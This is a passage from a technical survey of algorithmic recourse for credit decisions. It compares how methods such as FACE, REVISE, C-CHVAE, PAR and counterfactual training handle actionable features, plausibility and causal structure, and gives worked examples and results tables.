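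Two studies of the Give Me Some Credit data show how much the sorting matters. Both treat age and number of dependents as immutable and let people change their income, property loans, credit lines and use of available credit. Ustun and colleagues also list the debt ratio and three counts of late payments as changeable, while Budde and colleagues put these four in the middle group. Under Ustun and colleagues' list, a flipset for a 28-year-old included reducing her count of payments 30 to 59 days late from one to zero, which she can't do at will because the payment is already late. It also included increasing her count of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one, because the fitted model gave that feature a positive weight and the list didn't rule out the change.

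Sorting features correctly takes causal knowledge. To decide whether a feature is immutable or only beyond a person's direct control, a designer has to know whether anything the person can act on affects it. According to Karimi and colleagues, an immutable feature also restricts its causes, so if race cannot change, neither can anything upstream of it in the causal graph. Features in the middle group place no such restriction on their causes. The three-way list therefore requires at least part of the causal graph that the two-way list was meant to replace.

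### Lists for individual applicants

Even a correctly sorted list describes people in general. Some applicants can work more hours, but one who cares for a parent may not be able to. In April 2026, Budde and colleagues studied what happens when each person has her own list. They proposed asking applicants in advance which features they cannot change and, optionally, having them rank or score the others by difficulty. They drew the answers at random instead of asking real applicants, so their results show how individual limits affect a search for advice, but not what limits people have.

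The main test compared two methods on simulated loan data with known causal equations, in which people could act on income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. An "oracle" had the true equations, searched a grid of actions for each person and accepted only profiles at least as probable as the person's original one. A neural network learned to recommend actions directly, with a penalty for improbable profiles rather than a ban. Validity was assessed on the profile that the action produces according to the causal model.

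| Features each person could change | Oracle: valid advice | Oracle: mean cost | Network: valid advice | Network: plausible profiles | Network: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 89% | 0.069 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 69% | 0.073 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.078 | 99% | 48% | 0.090 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.077 | 84% | 26% | 0.076 |

When each person had one changeable feature, the oracle found valid advice for fewer than a quarter of them. That share rose to 88%, at a mean cost of 0.135, when Budde and colleagues dropped the plausibility requirement, so most of the others could still have got the loan, but only with an unusual profile. The costs in the table look stable partly because they are averaged only over valid advice, so the people who are hardest to help drop out of the average as the lists get shorter.

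The network's advice stayed valid at the expense of plausibility. On the Give Me Some Credit data, where the network had to learn the equations from an assumed graph, random individual limits reduced the share of valid advice from 88% to 75% and the share of plausible profiles from 96% to 89%. The mean cost fell from 0.58 to 0.55.

Preferences left more applicants with valid advice than prohibitions did. When the simulated applicants ranked all four features by difficulty, the oracle still found valid advice for 96% of them. The share told to change their least preferred feature fell from 61% to between 39% and 49%, depending on how steeply the cost function rose with difficulty. But an applicant who cannot change a feature may still be told to change it if she can express only a preference.

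Individual lists can also reveal inequalities that a common list hides. In one simulation, each person could change only two features, and race affected only which two they were likely to be. This alone produced differences between racial groups in the cost and plausibility of the advice.

The value of a permitted change depends on its place in the causal graph. Budde and colleagues ran a version in which, for people with one changeable feature, that feature tended to be near the start of the graph, such as income, which affects savings. The oracle found valid advice for 26% of them. When the feature tended to be near the end, such as savings, the oracle found valid advice for 17%. Both groups have lists of the same length, and nothing in the lists would explain the difference.

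Individual lists fit the advice better to the person, but they do not replace a causal model. Budde and colleagues supply that model separately and add the lists to it. Without one, a more accurate list can lead to worse advice. Suppose the applicant with two years in her job has no chance of promotion but has an offer of $60,000 elsewhere. If the lender asks which features she can change, she will truthfully name income, and the lender will give her the advice that lowers her score to −4.

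The lender would do better to ask the applicant about actions than about features. If she mentions the job offer, the lender can check how taking it would change both entries in the formula. Ustun and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't require asking her. A flipset shows only some of the features, so the lender could add a list of those that must not change. The applicant knows that a new job would reset her years, and only needs to learn that the lender counts them. They also mention adding a safety margin to the advice, but covering the loss of two years in a job would take a margin of $40,000 in extra income.

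The warning helps only with side effects the applicant can foresee. She knows how resigning affects her length of employment, but she may not know how much her spending will rise with her pay, or how a credit bureau will respond when she pays off a card. The warning also reveals more about the model, and Barocas and colleagues expect lenders to resist that kind of disclosure.

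## Counterfactuals kept close to real data: plausibility as the stand-in

An applicant may not foresee how much her spending will rise with her pay, but the lender has records of what many people on higher pay spend, and a plausibility requirement uses them. In the cash-loan example, income must exceed spending by 1. Suppose that people's spending stays close to 0.6 × income − 0.1. The applicant, with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, is exactly on this line. The non-causal advice was to raise her income to 1.5 and leave her spending at 0.5, but people who earn 1.5 typically spend about 0.8, so a search restricted to realistic profiles would reject it. The first profile on the line that qualifies for the loan has an income of 2.25 and spending of 1.25, which is where she would end up if she earned 1.25 more.

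Plausibility leads to the right target here because income's effect on spending makes the two correlated in the data. In *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument against relying on lists of permitted changes. Acting on a flipset could affect features it leaves out, and they expected modelling the data distribution to reduce this problem.

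### Profiles that nobody has

*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) shows that without a plausibility requirement, a counterfactual can land where there are no data. In its simulation, 10,000 points with two features are drawn from three clusters, and the model accepts anyone whose second feature exceeds 6. For refused people in the lower right cluster, the method of Ustun and colleagues raised only the second feature, because it favours few changes, and so moved them to the empty upper right corner of the plot.

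They also describe a hypothetical 22-year-old without a college degree who was refused credit. One method recommends that she cut her card debt from 5,000 to 3,500 and raise her savings from 200 to 600. Another recommends that she raise her monthly income from 2,500 to 10,000 and cut her other loans from five to two. Some people earn 10,000 a month, but few of them are 22 and without a degree.

Another reason to avoid empty regions is that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near the boundary between acceptance and refusal, as Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) point out in *FACE*. An applicant who moves there may get the loan and then default on it. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) gives an example where the shortest route across the boundary is to lower one's credit score and slightly increase one's bank balance. This takes the applicant away from the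 people with good outcomes, while a route that follows the data arguably makes her a better candidate. According to Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, searches for the nearest accepted profile can come close to producing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to exploit a weakness in the model.

### FACE: a path through real cases

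Poyiadzi and colleagues wanted the route to the new profile to be realistic as well as the profile itself. Telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double her salary is little help, they argue, if she would first have to improve her skills. Their method, FACE, works in four steps:

1. Treat each person in the training data as a point, and link two points if they are close together and the designer permits the move. The designer can rule out moves that change a person's sex or lower her age.
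2. Give each link the weight −log p̂(m) · d, where d is its length and p̂(m) is the estimated density of the data at its midpoint.
3. Select as targets the real people whom the model accepts with enough confidence and who lie in a dense enough region.
4. Find the path with the lowest total weight from the refused person to a target, using a standard shortest-path algorithm.

The logarithm gives links through sparse regions a high weight for their length. For example, a direct link of length 1.5 with a midpoint density of 0.001 has a weight of 6.9 × 1.5, or about 10.4. A detour over two links of length 1, each with a midpoint density of 0.1, has a total weight of about 4.6. FACE would select the detour, although it is longer.

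An applicant can also remove links she objects to, such as those that involve a divorce. The result is a real person's profile and a series of intermediate profiles leading to it. Using a real person's profile rules out impossible combinations of features.

An applicant may not be able to follow the path. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on FACE, describes the link between a path and actionability as a hypothesis. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on an artificial dataset and on images of handwritten digits, where the path led from one zero through other zeros to an eight. They did not test how well the suggested profiles match the changes that really occur, and left that for later work.

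### REVISE and C-CHVAE: searching a generative model

REVISE, a method by Joshi and colleagues, can recommend a profile that no one in the data has, as long as it is realistic. It uses a generative model, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. For credit data, they used a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a profile into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into a profile. The decoder tends to produce realistic profiles because it was trained only on real ones.

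The search starts from the person's own code and adjusts the code z in small steps to reduce

ℓ(f(G(z)), 1) + λ · c(x, G(z))

where G is the decoder and f the lender's model. The first term penalises profiles that the model would refuse, and the second penalises distance from the person's present profile x. The search stops when the model accepts the decoded profile, and the differences from x become the advice. Wachter and colleagues balanced the same two aims, but their search moved through the feature values themselves. A small step in the code usually changes several features at once. On data about credit card clients, REVISE changed a median of nine features, compared with two for the method of Ustun and colleagues.

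One client in these data had a latest payment of 80 and a largest payment over six months of 110. The method of Ustun and colleagues recommended a latest payment of 6,010 but left the largest payment at 110, which is arithmetically impossible. Modelling the data should prevent this kind of error, yet for the same client REVISE recommended a latest bill of 2,060 and a largest bill over six months of 1,549. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this contradiction and suggest searching over the feature values directly, with added constraints. Their decoder only approximated a relation that holds by definition, so we can hardly rely on it to reproduce causal relations exactly.

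Joshi and colleagues also adapted REVISE to models that estimate the effect of a treatment. They used records of low-weight twins, where the "treatment" was being the heavier twin and the outcome was death within a year. They held only the child's sex and month of birth fixed. One piece of advice was to reduce the mother's number of earlier births from eight to one, and they acknowledge that such advice is not practical. The causal model covered the treatment and the outcome, but not what a parent could do about the other features.

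C-CHVAE, the method of Pawelczyk and colleagues, builds fixed features into the generative model. The designer divides the features into protected ones, such as age, and free ones. The autoencoder learns how the free features are distributed among people who share the same protected features. For the 22-year-old without a degree, the search therefore stays among profiles typical of her age and education.

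The method searches for advice by sampling codes at random from a thin shell around the person's code, decoding them, adding her protected features unchanged, and submitting the resulting profiles to the lender's model. If the model rejects them all, the method tries a slightly larger shell. Once the model accepts at least one profile, the method returns the accepted profile whose code is nearest to hers. If the search leaves the range of codes found in the training data, the method reports that no accepted profile is consistent with the data.

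Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE with three other methods on two credit datasets. C-CHVAE recommended fewer outliers, by up to 20 percentage points on the Give Me Some Credit data, and its recommended profiles were more often connected to those of correctly accepted people. But these profiles also tended to require larger changes, measured in percentiles of the population. The nearest accepted profile is often unusual, so a method that rules out unusual profiles has to search further away.

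### PAR: the most likely accepted profile

An autoencoder produces realistic profiles but does not give the exact probability of any of them. Two methods from 2026 use probabilistic circuits, which do. A circuit starts with simple distributions over single features and combines them in layers. Product layers multiply distributions over different features, and sum layers take weighted averages of distributions over the same features. If the circuit's structure is suitably restricted, one pass through it gives the exact probability of a profile.

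Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, train one circuit on people with the favourable outcome, which gives a distribution p⁺, and another on people with the unfavourable outcome, which gives p⁻. They then define the best advice as the solution of

maximise log p⁺(x′) subject to f(x′) = 1 and x′ ∈ F(x)

where F(x) contains the profiles that respect the person's fixed features, a budget for the number of changes, and any hand-written rules linking features. This reverses the roles in the usual search, which minimises distance and treats plausibility as a constraint.

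Solving this problem separately for each applicant would be slow, so PAR trains a neural network to propose solutions. The network receives the applicant's fixed features, the likelihood of her current profile, and a summary of how near and how typical the closest accepted profiles are. The designer first divides continuous features into bins, and the network outputs a probability for every possible value of each changeable feature. Training rewards proposals that the lender's model accepts, that change few features, and that are likely under p⁺ but unlikely under p⁻. A short local search then undoes unnecessary changes and tries to fix proposals that the lender's model rejects.

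The researchers tested PAR on census data (the Adult dataset), the German credit data and Give Me Some Credit. They measured plausibility by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better and a score 1 point lower means a likelihood about 2.7 times as high. On the census data, PAR with local search scored 11.3, compared with 14.5 for one version of FACE and 12.9 for LiCE, an optimisation method that also uses a circuit. But PAR's profiles were further from the applicants' own, with a weighted distance of 6.4, compared with 4.8 for FACE and 1.7 for LiCE.

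These likelihoods are not strictly comparable, because PAR's scores come from a circuit over binned features and the other methods' scores come from a circuit over the original values. Some of the other differences between the methods seem to depend on the test conditions. Only 6% of LiCE's advice on the Give Me Some Credit dataset was valid in this comparison, but all of it was valid in a later comparison by some of the same researchers.

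A profile can become more like those of accepted applicants and still fall short of the acceptance threshold. In one experiment, researchers removed the training term that rewards acceptance and kept both likelihood terms. On the census data, 87% of the proposals were still valid, but only 18% were valid on Give Me Some Credit and 5% on the German data.

### Tractable Recourse Distributions

PAR returns one profile. The Tractable Recourse Distributions of Sabu and colleagues, published in August 2026, instead give each applicant a probability distribution over many possible profiles. They start from p⁺ and shift it towards profiles that are closer to hers, an operation called exponential tilting:

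p̃(x′ | x) = p⁺(x′) · exp(−δ‖x′ − x‖₁ − ν‖x′ − x‖₀) / Z

Here ‖x′ − x‖₁ is the total size of the changes and ‖x′ − x‖₀ is the number of features changed. The weights δ and ν determine how strongly the distribution favours small changes and few changes, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a common profile has a probability of 0.02 under p⁺ and requires two changes with a total size of 3. A rarer profile has a probability of 0.001 and requires one change of size 1. Before tilting, the common profile is 20 times as likely. With δ = 1 and ν = 0.5, it is only 1.6 times as likely. With δ = 2 and the same ν, the rarer profile is 4.5 times as likely as the common one.

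Tilting usually makes a complex distribution hard to compute, but a circuit avoids this problem. The cost is a sum over features, so its exponential is a product of one factor per feature. One can therefore reweight each single-feature distribution at the bottom of the circuit, then pass the new totals upwards to adjust the weights of the sums. The result is another circuit, so one need not train a new model for each applicant.

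The method then fixes the immutable features, draws 10,000 profiles, discards those that the lender's model rejects or that break a declared causal rule, and clusters the rest. The applicant receives one profile from each cluster.

Sabu and colleagues compared the method with LiCE, with a version of LiCE that has no likelihood term (MIO), and with DiCE, which searches for several accepted profiles that differ from each other. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) and distance of the profiles that met all the constraints. Lower is better for both.

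| Method | Census: NLL | Census: distance | German credit: NLL | German credit: distance | Give Me Some Credit: NLL | Give Me Some Credit: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 26.3 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 17.1 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| MIO | 19.4 | 6.5 | 33.0 | 2.7 | 18.8 | 3.6 |
| LiCE | 12.1 | 10.4 | 22.4 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 6.1 |
| Tractable Recourse Distributions | 14.2 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 12.2 |

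Comparing MIO with LiCE gives the best indication of how much distance plausibility adds, because the two methods differ only in the likelihood term. Including that term increased the distance by about 60% on the census data and 70% on Give Me Some Credit, but not at all on the German data, where equally close and much more typical profiles were available. On the census data, NLL improved by 7.3, which means LiCE's profiles were roughly 1,500 times as likely as MIO's.

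Tractable Recourse Distributions required larger changes than LiCE on all three datasets, and on the census data their profiles were also less likely on average. However, they gave people more varied options. LiCE returned ten profiles per person, but nearly all of them changed the same set of features. Tractable Recourse Distributions returned about four profiles per person on the census data, with an average of 2.5 different sets of changed features. They also found a usable profile for everyone on all three datasets, while LiCE did so for 89% of people on the census data.

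Stronger tilting brings the advice closer to the applicant but can leave some people without any. When Sabu and colleagues raised δ from 0.6 to 4 on the census data, the average distance fell from 13.4 to 9.7, but the share of people with a usable profile fell from 100% to 58%. At δ = 4, so much of the distribution lay near the refused profiles that few samples crossed the boundary.

All five methods take the lender's model as given, although a designer can also train the model with plausibility as a goal. The tests of PAR and Tractable Recourse Distributions check whether the model accepts the promised profile. They do not estimate what would happen to an applicant who acted on the advice.

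### The same data with the arrow reversed

In a made-up example, two features, x₁ and x₂, each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. An applicant is at (0, 0), and the lender accepts her if x₁ + x₂ is at least 3.

If the data follow a normal distribution, one can measure how unusual a profile is by its squared Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlation into account:

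D² = (x₁² − 1.6·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36

For the profile (2, 0), D² is 4/0.36, or 11.1. For (2, 1.6), it is only 4, although this profile is further from the applicant in ordinary distance. About 14% of people are at least as unusual as (2, 1.6), and only 0.4% are at least as unusual as (2, 0). Plausibility therefore strongly favours (2, 1.6), which also meets the lender's threshold with a total of 3.6.

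Whether the applicant can get there by raising x₁ depends on whether x₁ causes x₂, through x₂ = 0.8·x₁ + U, or x₂ causes x₁, through x₁ = 0.8·x₂ + U. The two models produce exactly the same data if the cause and the noise term U are independent and normally distributed, and U has a variance of 0.36. The applicant's noise term is zero in both models.

| Action | If x₁ causes x₂ | If x₂ causes x₁ |
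|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ to 2 | (2, 1.6), accepted | (2, 0), refused |
| Raise x₂ to 2 | (0, 2), refused | (1.6, 2), accepted |
| Set x₁ to 2 and x₂ to 1.6 | (2, 1.6), accepted | (2, 1.6), accepted |

In the first world, the plausible profile correctly predicts what happens when she raises x₁. In the second, raising x₁ leaves x₂ at 0, and the lender refuses her. A hidden common cause alone could also produce the same correlation, in which case raising either feature would leave the other unchanged.

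A better density estimate cannot solve this problem, even with unlimited data, just as it could not for the mortgage applicant whose savings and debt fitted two causal graphs. Restricting the data to accepted people would not help either, because the accepted people are also the same under both graphs. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that observational data alone do not determine the causal graph or its equations. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* therefore assumes that the graph is known or that experts can supply it.

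The last row of the table suggests that an applicant can avoid the problem by setting both features herself. As in the salary example, she then reaches the promised profile whichever way the arrow points. But her changes have a total size of 3.6, compared with 2 for the right single action.

The comparison is similar if she does no more than necessary. The most plausible profile that the lender accepts is (1.5, 1.5), with a D² of 2.5. Setting both features to 1.5 takes a total change of 3. If she knew which feature causes the other, she could raise the cause by 1.67 and let the effect follow, so following the advice takes 1.8 times as much change on her part.

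She also has to carry out all of the advice. She cannot tell from the profile (1.5, 1.5) whether she must change both values herself or whether changing one will change the other. If she raises only x₁ to 1.5 and waits for x₂ to follow, her total reaches 2.7 in the first world and 1.5 in the second, and the lender refuses her in both.

Advice to change both features also works only if she can change both directly. If she has no direct control over x₂, she can only try raising x₁, and whether a rise of 1.67 is enough depends on the causal arrow between x₁ and x₂, which the data don't determine.

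### A path through other people's lives

FACE divides a large change into small steps, but this does not avoid the problem. In the two-feature example, its path would run through the dense region from (0, 0) towards (1.5, 1.5), past people with slightly higher values of both features. If x₂ causes x₁, an applicant who raises x₁ leaves this path at the first step, because her x₂ does not change. The points along the path are different people, and perhaps none of them has ever moved from one point to the next.

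Each link also has the same weight in both directions. Unless the designer forbids one direction, a path from low savings to high savings has the same total weight as the path back, although Karimi and colleagues observe that spending money is easier than saving it.

In *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, Asemota and Hooker (2024) criticize density more generally as a measure of plausibility. A profile in a dense region could belong to some person, but recourse requires a profile that this particular applicant could reach. They also warn that if a model uses ethnicity, the data may be densest around the ethnic majority, which leads to worse explanations for minorities.

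They propose using records that follow the same people over time. Let Dᵢ be the change in person i's features between two dates. To judge a recommended change x′ − x, one finds the s observed changes that are most similar to it and averages their distances from it:

L = (1/s) · Σ ‖(x′ − x) − Dᵢ‖

A low value means that several people have changed in a similar way. The measure can rule out advice to change profession and also increase time in the current job, even if many people in the new profession have been in their jobs for a long time.

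Such records can sometimes show which of two features causes the other. Suppose that an outside shock hits only one of the features between the two dates, and that any effect on the other appears by the second date. If x₁ causes x₂, a shock to x₁ changes both features, while a shock to x₂ changes only x₂. If x₂ causes x₁, the pattern is reversed. But if shocks hit both features between the two dates, the changes can be as ambiguous as the original data.

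Asemota and Hooker also point out that the records do not show how far people's changes were intentional. If someone's income rose because her employer gave everyone a raise, that is no evidence that an applicant could bring about the same rise. And once people follow recommendations, their changes may no longer resemble those in the records.

### Real actions that lead to rare profiles

A plausibility requirement can also exclude advice that would work. Suppose that x₂ causes x₁ and the applicant cannot change x₂. She can still get the loan by raising x₁ to 3, which takes her to (3, 0). For this profile D² is 25, and only about four people in a million have a profile that unusual. A density threshold like the one in FACE would almost certainly rule it out, so she would not learn that she has a way to get the loan. Many of the people with one changeable feature in the simulations of Budde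 and colleagues were in this position.

Someone who acts on a feature directly is likely to end up with an unusual profile. In this world, most people with a high x₁ have it because their x₂ is high. An applicant who raises x₁ without raising x₂ breaks that pattern, so succeeding makes her profile look implausible.

Methods that condition on fixed features, such as C-CHVAE and Tractable Recourse Distributions, partly solve this problem. If the designer marks x₂ as fixed, these methods compare the applicant only with people whose x₂ is also 0, which rules out profiles such as (1.5, 1.5) as alternatives to (3, 0). This comparison is right if x₂ causes x₁. But if x₁ causes x₂, raising x₁ to 3 would also raise x₂ to 2.4, and the applicant would have changed x₁ by nearly twice as much as she needed to.

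Conditioning also can't supply missing data. Few people are near (3, 0), so the generative model and the lender's classifier have little data to learn from there, and the lender has little evidence about whether such an applicant would repay.

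## Counterfactual training: building both stand-ins into the classifier

A lender's classifier may accept profiles that resemble no real borrower, and the methods described so far have to avoid those profiles when searching for a counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Training* (January 2026), Altmeyer and colleagues instead train the classifier so that the search is more likely to end at a realistic profile and decisions depend less on features people cannot change.

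Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, had already trained models with recourse in mind. They adapted adversarial training, which normally trains a model to keep its decision when someone alters an input slightly. Their version trains the model to switch from refusal to acceptance for at least one of a set of permitted changes, so that most refused people have a way to get accepted. It does not check whether the resulting profiles look like those of real borrowers.

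### The training loop

Counterfactual training works for classifiers that learn by gradient descent, such as neural networks. Each pass through the data has four steps:

1. Draw a random group of people from the training data. For each, pick a target class other than the one the model currently predicts, and a real member of that class.
2. Search for a counterfactual from each person's profile, usually for up to 30 steps. A counterfactual counts as finished once the model gives the target class a high enough probability, which was 50% in most of the experiments.
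3. Keep an unfinished version of each counterfactual too, namely the last one in which no feature had moved by more than a small amount ε.
4. Update the model's weights using the ordinary training examples and both kinds of counterfactual.

The next pass starts from the updated model, so the counterfactuals change as the model does. The update minimises

L(x, y) + λ₁ · [s(x′) − s(x⁺)] + λ₂ · L(x″, y″) + λ₃ · [s(x⁺)² + s(x′)²]

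Here L is the usual penalty for a wrong classification, and s is the model's raw score for the target class, before it becomes a probability. x is a training example and y is its true class. The finished counterfactual is x′, its real counterpart is x⁺, and the unfinished counterfactual is x″. y″ is the class of the person from whom the search for x″ started.

The first term keeps the model accurate. The second, called the contrastive divergence, raises the score of the real member and lowers the score of the counterfactual. If the search keeps ending at unrealistic profiles, the model becomes less likely to accept them, so later searches end elsewhere. Once the counterfactuals resemble real members, the raising and lowering roughly cancel.

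The third term treats the unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples. They differ only slightly from a real person, so the model should still assign them that person's class. The search passes through them anyway, so this term needs hardly any extra computation. The last term limits the size of the scores, because the model could otherwise keep reducing the second term by making them larger.

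### Masking features that may not change

In a linear model, the second term moves each weight in proportion to x⁺ − x′. Suppose all features run from 0 to 1. A counterfactual x′ has an age of 0.4 and savings of 0.5, and its real counterpart x⁺ has an age of 0.9 and savings of 0.8. The term then raises the weight on age in proportion to 0.5 and the weight on savings in proportion to 0.3. The model would come to depend more on age, which a refused applicant cannot change.

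Altmeyer and colleagues prevent this by masking. If age is immutable, they replace the real person's age with the counterfactual's, so both are 0.4 and the push on the weight for age is zero. The push on the weight for savings is still 0.3. The search in step 2 also keeps age fixed. In an illustration with two features, labelled age and debt, ordinary training produced a linear classifier that was about equally sensitive to both. Counterfactual training tilted the boundary so that debt mattered more.

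*Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem, 2023) describes the software behind the experiments, which lets the designer choose whether each feature can change in both directions, only rise, only fall, or not change. For a feature that can only rise, masking applies only when the real person's value is lower than the counterfactual's. If the designer marked age as "can only rise" in the example above, the rule would not mask it, and the model would still learn to give age more weight. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore treat age as immutable, arguing that waiting many years for a loan is hardly feasible.

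Masking also weakens the plausibility requirement. After the replacement, the real counterpart has the applicant's age but the savings of someone much older. Counterfactual training compares a 22-year-old's remaining features with those of accepted people of all ages, so it can steer her towards savings that few people her age have. C-CHVAE instead compares her with other 22-year-olds.

### Faithfulness and the ECCCo generator

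The loop can only correct the model if the counterfactuals reveal what the model has learned. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues call this property faithfulness in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023). A counterfactual is faithful if it looks like a draw from p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution of the target class implied by the model with weights θ, whereas it is plausible if it looks like a draw from p(x | y⁺), the distribution of the class's real members.

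They illustrate the difference with a classifier that recognises handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. Three methods each altered an image of a nine until the classifier was almost certain it was a seven. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image that still looked like the original nine. A second method produced what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches a generative model, produced an image that looked much more like a seven. All three images are valid, so validity cannot show which best represents what the classifier has learned.

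Their own method, ECCCo, searches with the classifier alone. It minimises the classification loss for the target class plus three penalties:

- The distance from the person's present profile.
- The energy of the new profile, which is the negative of the raw score s. A profile has low energy if the model regards it as typical of the target class.
- The model's uncertainty, measured by how many classes remain credible for the new profile. This penalty comes from conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to calibrate such sets of classes.

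Tests on California housing data show why the choice of generator matters. They used two classifiers, an ensemble of ordinary neural networks and an ensemble of joint energy models, which also learn to generate realistic examples. Unfaithfulness is a counterfactual's average distance from examples generated by the classifier, and implausibility is its average distance from real members of the target class. Lower is better for both.

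| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The ordinary networks learned a much poorer representation of the data. This is obvious from ECCCo's profiles but not from REVISE's, which are equally realistic for both classifiers.

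*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (Altmeyer, 2026) therefore argues against "inducing plausibility at all costs". A separate generative model can "whitewash" an untrustworthy classifier by supplying realistic explanations that don't reflect what the classifier learned, and people may then trust the classifier when they shouldn't. Altmeyer recommends that explanations be faithful first and plausible second, and that designers who dislike a faithful explanation improve the classifier.

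Counterfactual training follows this recommendation. Any gradient-based generator can supply the counterfactuals, but those from REVISE already look realistic, so they leave little for training to correct. On synthetic data, training with REVISE usually gave the worst results and often made the final counterfactuals less plausible. For both training and the final tests, the main experiments use ECCCo without its uncertainty penalty.

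### Results on nine datasets

Altmeyer and colleagues compared counterfactual training with ordinary training on the same kind of neural network. They used four synthetic datasets with two features each, four real-world tabular datasets, and MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits. In the runs with protected features, they protected the first feature in the synthetic data, age in the tabular data, and the top and bottom five rows of pixels in the images.

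They measured implausibility in two ways. The first is the average distance from a counterfactual to real members of the target class. This can mislead, because if the real members form a ring, the empty centre has a lower average distance than any point on the ring. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the group of counterfactuals with the group of real members, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Cost is the total change in the features.

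The table shows the percentage change from ordinary to counterfactual training, so a negative number is an improvement. "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant at the 1% level.

| Dataset | Implausibility (distance) | Implausibility (distributions) | Cost, with protected features | Cost, nothing protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | −26 | −51 | −16 | +27 |
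| Circles | −59 | −94 | −43 | −40 |
| Moons | −20 | −8 (n.s.) | −5 | −33 |
| Overlapping clusters | +2 (n.s.) | +28 (n.s.) | −41 | −12 |
| Census | 0 (n.s.) | −34 | −4 (n.s.) | +5 (n.s.) |
| California housing | −11 | −63 | −44 | +33 |
| Credit card default | −10 | −50 | +18 | −27 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11 | −25 | −66 | +22 |
| MNIST | −6 | +70 (n.s.) | +35 | +41 |
| Average | −15.6 | −25.3 | −18.5 | +1.7 |

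The averages combine very different results. Much of the improvement in plausibility comes from the synthetic circles dataset. On the four real tabular datasets, the distance measure fell by only about 8% on average, while the distribution measure fell by about 43%. The MNIST result for the distribution measure is nearly uninformative because its standard error is 218 percentage points, yet including it lowers the average reduction from 37% to 25%.

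After counterfactual training, average validity, the share of counterfactual profiles that the model accepts, fell from 0.94 to 0.91 with no features protected and from 0.89 to 0.83 with some protected. The first decline would have been larger without the synthetic circles dataset, where validity rose from 0.51 to 1. On the other eight datasets, average validity fell from almost 1 to 0.90. The largest declines were on the census data, from 0.99 to 0.68, and on the credit card data, from 1 to 0.72.

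Altmeyer and colleagues do not regard this as a defect. They stopped each search after a fixed number of steps, and a longer search would find more valid profiles. They also argue that a valid profile is of little use if it requires enormous changes. But the measures of cost and plausibility cover only valid counterfactuals, so they leave out the failed searches, which give an applicant no advice and make up more than a quarter of all searches on the census and credit card data.

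Accuracy on unaltered test data hardly changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. That dataset also had the 66% reduction in cost. A lender that adopts the method changes its lending decisions as well as its advice, and in this case it would make more mistakes.

### Did masking make recourse cheaper?

If masking works as intended, the model should depend less on age, and advice that doesn't involve changing age should require smaller changes to other features. Altmeyer and colleagues checked the first effect with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

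| Dataset | Sensitivity to age, ordinary training | Sensitivity to age, counterfactual training | Change in cost with age protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.74 | 0.48 | −4% (n.s.) |
| California housing | 0.05 | 0.04 | −44% |
| Credit card default | 0.20 | 0.00 | +18% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.16 | 0.71 | −66% |

The results on the two credit datasets contradict the expected pattern. The model for credit card clients stopped using age altogether, but its advice then required larger changes. On Give Me Some Credit, advice required much smaller changes even though the model became over four times as sensitive to age, so something other than reduced dependence on age must explain the improvement.

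Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that greater plausibility raised the cost on the credit card clients dataset by more than masking reduced it. This is hard to reconcile with the 27% reduction in cost that counterfactual training achieved on the same dataset when no features were protected. They offer three possible reasons for the increased sensitivity on Give Me Some Credit: the data may violate the assumptions of their proof, other parts of the training may outweigh the masking, or the reference point for integrated gradients may not suit this dataset.

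The proof covers a linear classifier. It assumes that the features are normally distributed and uncorrelated within each class, with the same variances in every class, and that at least one unprotected feature helps to distinguish the classes. Each feature's weight then depends only on its own variance and the gap between its class averages. Without masking, the second term of the objective tends to widen the existing difference in weights for age. Masking removes this effect for age but not for the other features, so the model becomes less sensitive to age relative to them.

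If salary affects savings, the two will normally be correlated within each class. The proof therefore does not cover the applicant whose savings depend on her salary, or most other people whose features affect one another.

### Distributions and the process behind them

Altmeyer and colleagues describe the explanations from their trained models as "compliant with the underlying data-generating process". The ECCCo paper likewise equates plausibility with following that process. A data-generating process determines what happens when somebody acts, as well as what the data look like. But the paper's formal definition of plausibility requires only that a counterfactual look like a draw from the target class, and both measures of implausibility compare counterfactuals with existing data.

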